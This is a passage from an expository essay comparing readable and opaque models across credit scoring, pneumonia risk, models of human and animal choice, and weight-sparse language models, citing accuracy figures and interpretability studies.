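Comparisons of credit scores often use AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Suppose two defaulters have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three people who repaid have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too high.

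In 2018 FICO, as Fair Isaac is now known, supplied data for a competition on explaining opaque models. The table had 23 columns about people's credit histories, and the task was to predict who would default. According to Rudin and her colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both readable and accurate on these data. The results over ten test sets were:

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
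| Random forest | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.795 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.806 |

The last model was designed to be readable. It gives a separate small score for each group of related columns, such as those about late payments, and combines these scores. Its lead is too small to mean much, since each model's AUC typically varied by 0.02 or 0.03 from one test set to another. But the comparison shows no sign that making the model interpretable made its predictions worse. Even a single decision tree with seven endpoints, found in 8.1 seconds, was right about 72% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the additive model and 72.2% for the network.

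The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. Shuffling a column that contained an outside estimate of each person's risk raised the error of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit people were using. Someone who studied only one of these models to learn why people default could mistake a feature of that model for a fact about borrowers. Studying a single training run of AlphaZero carries a similar risk.

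Rudin's group, which builds readable methods, produced much of this evidence, so a study by economists that reached a different conclusion is useful. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, considers a lender whose regulator has slightly different goals, such as similar approval rates for minority and other applicants. The regulator can insist on a simple model that it understands completely, or allow a complex one and restrict what a short summary of that model may look like. The researchers compared these policies using credit records with more than 500 columns. They trained boosted trees on over 200,000 borrowers and tested the results on others.

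With no regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a linear model with a few variables reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions much worse. When the regulator checked a general summary of the complex model, the gap fell to 0.9 points. It fell almost to zero when the summary focused on the variables most closely related to group differences, and the complex model still predicted risk well.

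The comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models, because it uses a linear model with a few variables, which Rudin considers too simple. Blattner and colleagues might have found a smaller difference with additive curves or an optimised scorecard. Their data were also much richer than FICO's 23 columns, which gives a complex model more information to use. Still, their result suggests that a partial understanding of an opaque model can be enough for a specific purpose, since the regulator could reduce the disparity it cared about without following the whole calculation.

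### Pneumonia and asthma

In the best-known medical case, the most accurate model on the available data was opaque, and people decided not to use it. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression.

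Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, without the care that kept them alive.

The researchers could have deleted the rule from the readable model. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could be sure, or know what similar patterns it also contained. The researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. The network was more accurate only as long as doctors went on treating asthma patients as before.

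In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues and used an additive model with curves for single columns and a limited number of interactions between pairs of them. It was at least as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and doctors could see the effect of asthma on a graph and correct it. Much of the network's original lead therefore seems to have come from the weakness of the readable models available at the time.

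Readability can improve accuracy when it helps people find mistakes in the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments led the team to correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions much more. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this benefit, as well as the time engineers and analysts spend, which Rudin acknowledges can be considerable.

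### Comparisons across many datasets

The individual cases may be unrepresentative, and two broader comparisons from 2026 had more mixed results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) is mainly about how to judge explanations of opaque models, but it also reports how well several kinds of model predict. The opaque models were carefully tuned random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Eight of the 13 datasets had yes-or-no outcomes, for which AUC is a suitable measure.

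| Model | Average AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 11.7% |

The additive model put about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order than the opaque models did. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions, which an additive model of this kind cannot represent. The gap to the best opaque model on each dataset was probably larger, because 0.917 is an average over all four kinds of opaque model. But a readable model with a few interactions, like the one Caruana used, might have narrowed the gap.

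How large this gap seems depends on the starting point. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

If error is measured as the share of pairs ordered wrongly, a naive guess has an error of 50%. If the opaque models' 8.3% is the lowest possible error, the additive model's completeness is (50 − 10)/(50 − 8.3), or about 96%, and the linear model's is about 92%. A better opaque model would lower both completeness figures.

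The choice of datasets also matters. Three of the eight are medical, but the others include recognising spam, telling speech sounds apart and rating wine. Some of these tasks have much less noise than predicting whether someone will repay a loan, so Rudin's argument gives no reason to expect a tie on them. Selbæk and Hammer left out the one credit dataset they mention because most of its columns held only yes-or-no answers, which could not distinguish well between the explanation methods they were studying.

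The other comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, measured the accuracy and speed of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. It did not include opaque models, so it cannot show whether readability reduces accuracy. The most accurate method was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and can include some interactions. For predicting numbers, it led the rankings by a clear margin, and short equations found by symbolic regression were in the next group. For choosing between two categories, it had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart in accuracy.

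The researchers tested extrapolation on numerical tasks by removing a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and testing on that quarter. For house prices, this would mean training without the most expensive quarter of houses and then predicting their prices. The methods kept roughly the same order, though ordinary decision trees fell in the ranking. That is unsurprising, since a tree predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, which can't exceed the highest of them.

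Training with a program that searches for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as with the usual method, which adds one question at a time. The resulting trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* sets a strict standard that allows only a little extra computation, and a hundredfold increase would fail it. But the final training of each model was limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so the extra computation would matter little to a hospital or a bank.

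The models called "readable" in these comparisons vary widely in size, from a list of three rules to an explainable boosting machine that may have dozens of curves, each stored as a table of numbers. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) points out that the usual measures of size are not equivalent across types of model, so it is hard to say how much simpler one is than another. The most accurate readable models tend to be ones people can follow one column at a time, and few users could hold a large one in mind.

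### Tables and raw data

Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful columns, and accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in recognising images. If a photograph were a row in a table, each column would hold the brightness of one pixel. The same pixel may be part of a dog in one picture and part of the sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel alone wouldn't be much use. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every column, even when the picture still shows the same dog.

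*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise argues that boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tables, and that additive models remain competitive, particularly when there is little data. But each split in a tree uses only one column, so trees don't outperform networks on very large datasets whose columns have no clear meaning. The best opaque model for a table is therefore often a large collection of trees, and it may predict little or no better than a readable model.

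Before anyone trains a model on a table, people have already decided what to record. "Number of prior arrests" summarises years of police files in one number, and someone chose it because arrests seemed relevant. A network trained on images or protein sequences has to learn useful summaries from the data, and that may be most of what makes it opaque. If so, the success of readable risk scores depends on human work that comparisons of training times leave out. It also suggests using a network to turn raw data into a few meaningful columns, and a readable model to make the prediction from them. People could then check the last step, but they would still have to trust that a column labelled "tumour size" measured the size of the tumour.

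The SmartVault is on the other side of this divide because its predictor works from camera footage. Noise would also do little to help a readable model there, because whether the diamond is still on its pedestal is not a matter of chance.

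## Human and animal choices: networks first, readable programs after

Like a table of loan applicants, a record of someone choosing between slot machines has a few columns with clear meanings, and chance has a large influence on what comes next. Neural networks trained on large sets of these records usually predicted choices better than the models psychologists had built by hand, although Rudin's argument about noisy tables suggests that a short, readable model should predict them about as well as anything can. Researchers have since used AI systems to look for better readable models, and on some simple tasks they have closed most of the gap.

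### The task and the standard learning rule

In most of these studies, a person or animal chooses repeatedly between a few options whose rewards change over time, and can find out what an option is currently worth only by trying it. Psychologists call this a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. People press keys to earn points, rats poke their noses into one of two ports, and fruit flies walk into one of two scented arms of a maze. The model has to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards.

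The standard model keeps an estimate V of what each option is worth and updates it after every reward r:

new V = V + a(r − V).

The learning rate a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 0.5, a is 0.2 and the option gives a reward of 1. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the option gives no reward the next time, the estimate falls to 0.48.

A second formula turns the estimates into a prediction. With two options, the probability of choosing A is

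P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β measures how consistently the person picks the option that seems better. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 5, the model predicts A with a probability of 73%. Anyone can read this model. A person with a high a learns quickly from each reward, and a person with a low β often picks the option that seems worse.

Researchers score a model by averaging the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made. They usually use the geometric mean, which penalizes confident mistakes. A model that gave two of those choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A model that always gives two options equal probability scores 0.5.

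### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants had made more than 10 million choices. They turned each participant's session into a text that gave the instructions and then every choice and its result in order. Fine-tuning adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and took about five days on one processor.

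The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur gave the new participants' choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for a collection of hand-made models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the paper's average errors of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. Centaur predicted better than the hand-made models in all but one of the experiments compared.

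The hand-made models were at a disadvantage, though, because each used one set of constants for all participants. Binz and colleagues did this to predict people the models had never seen. If one person learns at a rate of 0.1 and another at 0.9, a model with a rate of 0.5 describes neither. Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far, so it can adjust to the individual as the session goes on. Psychologists often fit the constants separately for each person, and doing so here would probably remove some of Centaur's lead.

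Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task, in which each choice leads to one of two places, usually the same one, and the place determines the chance of a reward. The training data included a version about spaceships, and the new version was about magic carpets. Centaur's error on the new version was 0.51, against 0.61 for a hand-made model fitted to the spaceship version.

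On a bandit task with three options, Centaur's error was 0.42, while a hand-made model fitted to a two-option task had an error of 0.98, hardly better than guessing (1.10). But Centaur had trained on bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, so this test was closer to interpolation than extrapolation. A logical reasoning test was more demanding because the researchers had deliberately kept such problems out of the training data. Centaur's error on it was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92, with no hand-made model for comparison.

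The gain seems to come from the experimental data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that language models fine-tuned on the same experiments predict human choices better than models fine-tuned on other behavioural data or to follow general instructions.

### Prediction without explanation

Centaur's critics argue that predicting what people do is different from explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their underlying mental processes, and argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data closely. Nobody can trace how Centaur's 70 billion parameters produce a prediction, so psychologists who want to know why people switch slot machines learn little from its accuracy alone.

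Another objection comes from an experiment in which researchers removed crucial information about the task from Centaur's input, in some tests by replacing the instructions. Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the hand-made models, though a person given the wrong instructions would presumably have behaved differently. One likely explanation is that earlier choices contain a lot of information by themselves. If someone has pressed the same key nine times out of ten, that key is a good guess for the next press, whatever the game. This doesn't make the predictions less accurate, but some of their accuracy seems to have little to do with the task.

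Some tests in the original paper help answer this objection. In one, Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a two-option bandit task with its own choices fed back as input, so there was no human record to continue. It scored 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Another test used an experiment in which people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player. Centaur was right about 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, and the people in that experiment had shown a similar difference.

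These tests show that Centaur does more than repeat a participant's habits, but not that it reaches its choices the way people do. Its internal numbers also predict brain scans better than Llama's do, but this evidence has the same weakness as the chess probes. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step.

### Repairing a readable model

They also tried a small version of that step, using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. Psychologists had proposed three strategies: count the positive ratings, follow the most reliable expert who rated the products differently, or add up the ratings weighted by each expert's reliability.

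The researchers gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain what people were doing. One of its suggestions combined two of the known strategies: people count the positive ratings, and follow the most reliable expert only if the products are tied. This rule fitted the choices better than the three original strategies, but much worse than Centaur. Its AIC, a measure of misfit with a penalty for each adjustable constant, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

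Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices for which Centaur's predictions were most superior to the rule's. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. People were apparently not counting first and consulting the best expert only to break ties. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture:

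score = σ × (score from the reliable-expert strategy) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings).

In the reliable-expert strategy, the four experts' approvals are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two weakest like product B. The reliable-expert scores are then 1 for A and 0.375 for B, and the approval counts are 1 and 2. With σ = 0.5, the combined scores are 1 for A and about 1.19 for B, so the model favours B. With σ = 0.8, A still scores 1 but B scores 0.7, so the model favours A. The strict rule would favour B regardless of σ.

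The mixture's AIC was 71.7, as good as Centaur's. The comparison slightly favors the mixture, because the researchers fitted its constants to each participant's choices and had looked at some of those choices while designing it. There were also fewer than 100 participants. Still, this is a clear example of an opaque model helping people find a readable one that predicts equally well. The researchers didn't need to understand Centaur, because knowing which choices were predictable was enough to show them which of their own rule's errors were more than noise.

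### Networks small enough to draw

Other researchers have made the network itself small enough to understand. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses recurrent networks with a few units, each of which carries one number from one trial to the next as a kind of memory. The standard learning rule also carries forward one number for each option, so with two options it remembers as many numbers as a two-unit network. But the network is much freer in how it updates them. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 fitted parameters, while a classical model has between two and ten.

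Ji-An and colleagues studied six tasks, three with animals and three with people. In the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models they tried, and about as well as larger networks. In the human tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, although networks with two to four still outperformed classical models that stored the same number of quantities. The researchers acknowledge that some improvements were modest.

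The networks also needed more data, outperforming the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials from one animal. People in these experiments had completed only 150 to 200, so the researchers trained a large network on all the participants together, then trained a tiny one to imitate its predictions for each individual. This works with less data because a predicted probability of 70% contains more information than a single choice. For one mouse, the tiny network outperformed the best classical model after 350 trials instead of 3,000.

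A one-unit network is simple enough to draw completely. When there are two options, everything it remembers amounts to a single preference,

L = ln(P(A)/P(B)),

which is 0 when the options are equally likely and about 1 when the probability of A is 73%. The horizontal axis of the drawing shows L, and the vertical axis shows how much L changes after a trial. Four things can happen on each trial (A or B, rewarded or not), and each produces its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, the preference stops changing, so that is where it would settle if the same thing kept happening.

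Different theories produce different plots. Under the standard learning rule, repeated failures move the preference towards indifference (L = 0). An ideal reasoner who knows that one option is good whenever the other is bad would treat a failure of A like a success of B, so the curves for those two events would coincide.

For a network trained on one monkey's choices, the curves were separate and failures led to indifference, so this monkey behaved more like the learning rule. But some curves were bent in a way neither theory predicts. The monkey's learning rate seemed to depend on how strong its preference already was.

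For the two-unit network, the researchers drew a map in which arrows show how both remembered values change. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Under the standard rule with a learning rate of 0.2, an unrewarded choice lowers the chosen option's value to 0.16. If that value instead moves a fifth of the way towards the other option's, it rises to 0.26. When Ji-An and colleagues added this kind of drift to the standard rule, the readable model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

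This is a strong example of understanding a network after training, because people extracted a mechanism from it, wrote it down and showed that it accounted for most of the network's advantage. The drawings become impractical for networks with more than two units. For the human tasks, the researchers summarised each network with a linear formula, which leaves out any nonlinear behaviour.

### Searching for programs

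Symbolic regression, which recovered Newton's law from planetary data, is difficult to apply here because nobody can observe the quantities that change in a person's head. A newer approach searches for whole computer programs. It builds on FunSearch (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*), a method meant for problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to score.

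The search starts with a simple program that takes the last choice, the last reward and the program's own memory, and returns a probability for each option. A language model proposes a change to this program, such as letting the values of unchosen options fade. Gradient descent then fits the new program's constants to some of each person's or animal's sessions, and the program is scored on the others. Programs with good scores go back to the language model as examples for the next round.

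In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for psychology as CogFunSearch. On data from people, rats and fruit flies, its programs outperformed the best hand-made model for each species and closed most of the gap between those models and neural networks.

A successor does better. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, introduced DataDIVER, which uses a stronger search system from Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve. DataDIVER first searches for the most accurate program without regard to length, and then looks for simpler versions that keep most of the accuracy. The researchers tested the programs on people and animals whose data had played no part in the search. The differences in typical probability, in percentage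 points, were:

| Data | Most accurate programs compared with hand-made model | Most accurate programs compared with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | +0.50 | no significant difference |
| Fruit flies, two options | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three options | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

On the human data, the network was therefore about 6.7 points ahead of the hand-made model, and the programs closed about 87% of that gap. On the other four datasets, the programs matched or slightly outperformed the network. If a program counted as readable just because it is code, these results would be strong evidence that an opaque model has no advantage on these tasks.

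### How readable the programs are

The most accurate programs are hard to understand. They have sensible variable names and plenty of comments, but Kasenberg and colleagues describe them as overwhelmingly long and repetitive. One tracks 20 quantities and contains several overlapping versions of the same learning rule.

To find simpler programs, the researchers needed a score for complexity that a computer could calculate. They chose Halstead effort, a measure from the 1970s of how hard a program is for a programmer to follow. It counts the operators in a program, such as plus signs, and the operands, such as variables:

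effort = (N × log₂ η) × (η₁/2 × N₂/η₂).

Here N is the total number of symbols, η the number of different symbols, η₁ the number of different operators, N₂ the total number of operands, and η₂ the number of different operands. If we ignore the brackets, the standard learning rule, V = V + a × (r − V), has four operators, all different, and five operands, of which three are different. Its effort is (9 × 2.81) × (2 × 1.67), or about 84.

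DataDIVER searched for the program with the lowest Halstead effort among those that kept a set share of the best program's improvement over the hand-made model. A language model then rewrote most of the selected programs more clearly, and an automatic test checked that their output had not changed. The rewriting was needed because Halstead effort ignores names and layout, so a program gets the same score whether its variables have random strings for names or names like "learning rate".

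| Program | Share of the improvement it had to keep | Effort compared with the most accurate program | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | – | 100% | too complex to interpret readily |
| Lightly simplified | 90% | 30% | often impossible to understand fully |
| Moderately simplified | 75% | 14% | fully understandable with moderate effort |
| Most simplified | 50% | 10% | easy to understand |

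The last column records the judgement of the people who built the system, who are experts in this kind of model, so other readers might find the programs harder to understand. But the table gives an unusually direct estimate of how much predictive performance is lost by requiring a model that people can understand. Within this search, choosing a fully understood program lost up to a quarter of the improvement, and choosing an easily understood one lost up to half. For the human data, half of the improvement is about three percentage points.

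Nearly all the programs that DataDIVER found predicted significantly better than the hand-made models. The most simplified programs were also simpler than those models, with 59% of the hand-made models' Halstead effort on average. So part of the neural networks' original lead came from comparing them with readable models that people could have improved without making them more complicated. Caruana's work on pneumonia supports a similar conclusion about medical risk scores.

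### What people learned from the programs

In the human task, each key earned between 1 and 100 points. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs, the code was clear but suggested the wrong explanation, that the value of the chosen key changed gradually, as in the standard rule. They found the mistake by having a computer delete or simplify one operation at a time and measure how much each change reduced accuracy. The program predicted just as well if the latest reward replaced the old value. If a key with a value of 60 earns 80 points, its new value is 80, whereas the standard rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would give 66.

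The values of the other keys drift towards an average of recent rewards. Together, these two rules predict that a high reward on the last trial encourages people to press the same key again, but high rewards on earlier trials encourage them to switch, because those rewards have raised the values of the other keys. Under the standard rule, earlier rewards also encourage repetition. The researchers checked the data and found the pattern the programs had predicted.

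In another unusual rule, found in two of the simplified programs, the habit of repeating a key disappears completely after a single press of a different one. In the data, the chance of returning to a key after one switch rose with the length of the previous run of presses on it, for runs of up to about five, and then began to fall. Standard models predict that it keeps rising.

Both checks used the same dataset as the search, so new experiments would be stronger evidence. The researchers call the programs candidate hypotheses, since a program can predict choices well without working the way the brain does. But people could state them precisely and test them, which nobody has been able to do with most of what Centaur learned.

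### Programs that cheat

Automated search can also produce programs that score well for the wrong reasons. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo to prevent this. It rejects any program that gives different outputs when run twice on the same data, or that uses the choice it is supposed to predict or any later event. It also removes constants that duplicate one another or hardly differ between people.

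DisCo's programs outperformed standard hand-made models on tasks involving planning, learning and memory. The researchers compared them using BIC, which, like AIC, adds a penalty for each constant to the misfit. Lower scores are better. On the planning task, the better of two hand-made models scored 255 and DisCo's programs averaged 221. When the researchers switched off both safeguards and started from the simpler hand-made model, the average fell to 158, but scores varied enormously between runs. About 18% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict, so some of the apparent improvement was probably false.

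Kwon and colleagues judged readability partly by whether a program's constants meant anything outside the task. In the planning programs, one constant measures how much a person relies on knowledge of how the task works. It consistently tended to be lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQs, as earlier research had found, but the correlations were weak (about −0.2 for age and 0.1 to 0.2 for IQ). Without the check for rule-breaking, some runs produced better scores but different correlations.

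DisCo also produced a different explanation of how people learn. The hand-made model for the learning task has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The best DisCo program has only one learning rate, plus a rate of forgetting unchosen options that varies from person to person. This implies that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they should be to return to it when it becomes the best one. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their programs with a neural network, so their results don't show how much predictable behaviour the programs still miss.

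### How much is left to explain

Comparing a readable model with a network is useful because choices are partly random. If the readable model gives people's choices a typical probability of 60%, the other 40% might be noise or might reflect patterns that the model misses. If a network reaches 66% on new data, at least six of those 40 points are predictable. The network's score is only a lower limit on what could be predicted. On the monkey data, the network did worse than the hand-made model, probably because there were too few data to train it well. DataDIVER's programs improved on the hand-made model, even though someone relying on the network would have concluded that there was nothing left to explain. Most of the programs did this by separating a monkey's interest in new pictures from its estimate of their rewards.

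These results weaken the claim that science must fall far behind gradient descent, but they don't show that finding readable models takes as little computation as training networks. For each dataset, DataDIVER ran up to 12 searches of 100,000 steps each, using a large language model to propose changes. The networks it was compared with had at most 128 units, so training them probably took far less computation. However, the search replaced much of the considerable effort that psychologists had put into making models by hand.

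The tasks are also very simple. They offer only a few options, and a handful of remembered numbers is often enough to describe an animal's behaviour, so it isn't surprising that a short program can do nearly as well as a network. The programs still differed a good deal between tasks. The rule in which each reward replaces the old value came from the human data, while the programs for rats and flies combined several kinds of learning. None of these searches produced one readable model that works across many kinds of experiment, as Centaur does. The only readable model that Binz and colleagues got to match Centaur covers a single choice between two products.

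## Language models built to be readable

Centaur began as a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text. On simple choice tasks, researchers found readable programs that did almost as well as networks, but nobody has found one that predicts ordinary text nearly as well as a large network. Rudin's argument from many good models gives little reason to expect one, because it depends on there being a simple model that is already close to the best. Several groups have instead tried to make the network itself readable by restricting it during training. Their comparisons with ordinary networks are the most direct evidence on whether requiring readability makes a system uncompetitive.

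### Predicting the next word

Early language programs relied on grammars that people wrote by hand. One rule might allow a sentence to consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and others would define what each phrase can contain. Anyone could read the rules, but real writing kept breaking them, and every exception made the grammar longer and harder to keep consistent. A grammar also gives little information about which words are likely. After "She poured milk into her", it allows "coffee" and "bicycle" equally, since both are nouns. Programs that counted how often one word follows another predicted text better, and neural networks trained on large amounts of text later did much better still.

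Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A common measure of error is perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean, as for Centaur) that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the typical probability is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Training reduces the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

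### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit in one layer affects almost every unit in the next. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so some concepts have to share a unit.

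Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually removed more, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. They exempted a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, because people can read it directly.

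The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task alone. They used a second round of training to choose which units to keep, with a penalty for each unit kept, and froze the others at their average values. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers counted a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

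By this measure, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

### One circuit from start to finish

The clearest example is a circuit for closing strings in Python, where a quoted piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it started with. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

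Transformers contain two main kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an attention layer, each earlier token has a key, which affects how much weight it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The circuit works in three steps:

1. An early feed-forward layer calculates two numbers for the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
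2. Where the string should end, an attention layer uses the first number as the key and the second as the value. Most of the weight therefore goes to the opening mark, and the layer copies the number that gives its type.
3. If this number is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

In a made-up example, the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and five other tokens each get 0. The weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 99% of the weight. If its value is −1 and the other values are 0, the layer outputs about −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single mark.

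A person can hold all of this in mind at once, which is the most demanding grade of understanding, but it is only a tiny part of what the model does.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and classifies the list as nested if the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists of that length from flat ones. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

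Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. They predicted these mistakes from the mechanism, which meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion for understanding.

The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, and chose ones that looked simple. Each explanation took about a day. They were confident in their explanation of the circuit for strings and fairly confident in the one for brackets. They could only partly interpret the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

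### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues removed more weights from a network of a given size, its circuits became smaller and easier to read, but its predictions became worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and accuracy, because training had more places to put each connection. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small for a language model.

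They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. That is far too much for a competitive system, and even a tenfold difference worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Neither the estimate nor Christiano, Cotra and Xu's argument establishes whether the multiple grows as models become more capable.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the parts designed for this can do about 989 trillion calculations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so most of the calculations in the fast parts are multiplications by zero. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not make them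 as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. They consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way.

They also tried using a sparse model to understand an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges", which translate the internal numbers of one network into those of the other. When they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. This approach would let developers keep using the dense model, but someone would still have to pay to train the sparse one.

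### Whether the circuits are the real mechanism

A small circuit may be able to do a task without being the part of the model that normally does it. Freezing thousands of other units at their averages puts the network in a state it would never otherwise enter. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

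Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's value with one it had on some other text, instead of its average. Their circuits did not fully pass this test, and early results suggested that passing would be much harder. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because the mistake on long lists appeared in the complete model, with no units frozen.

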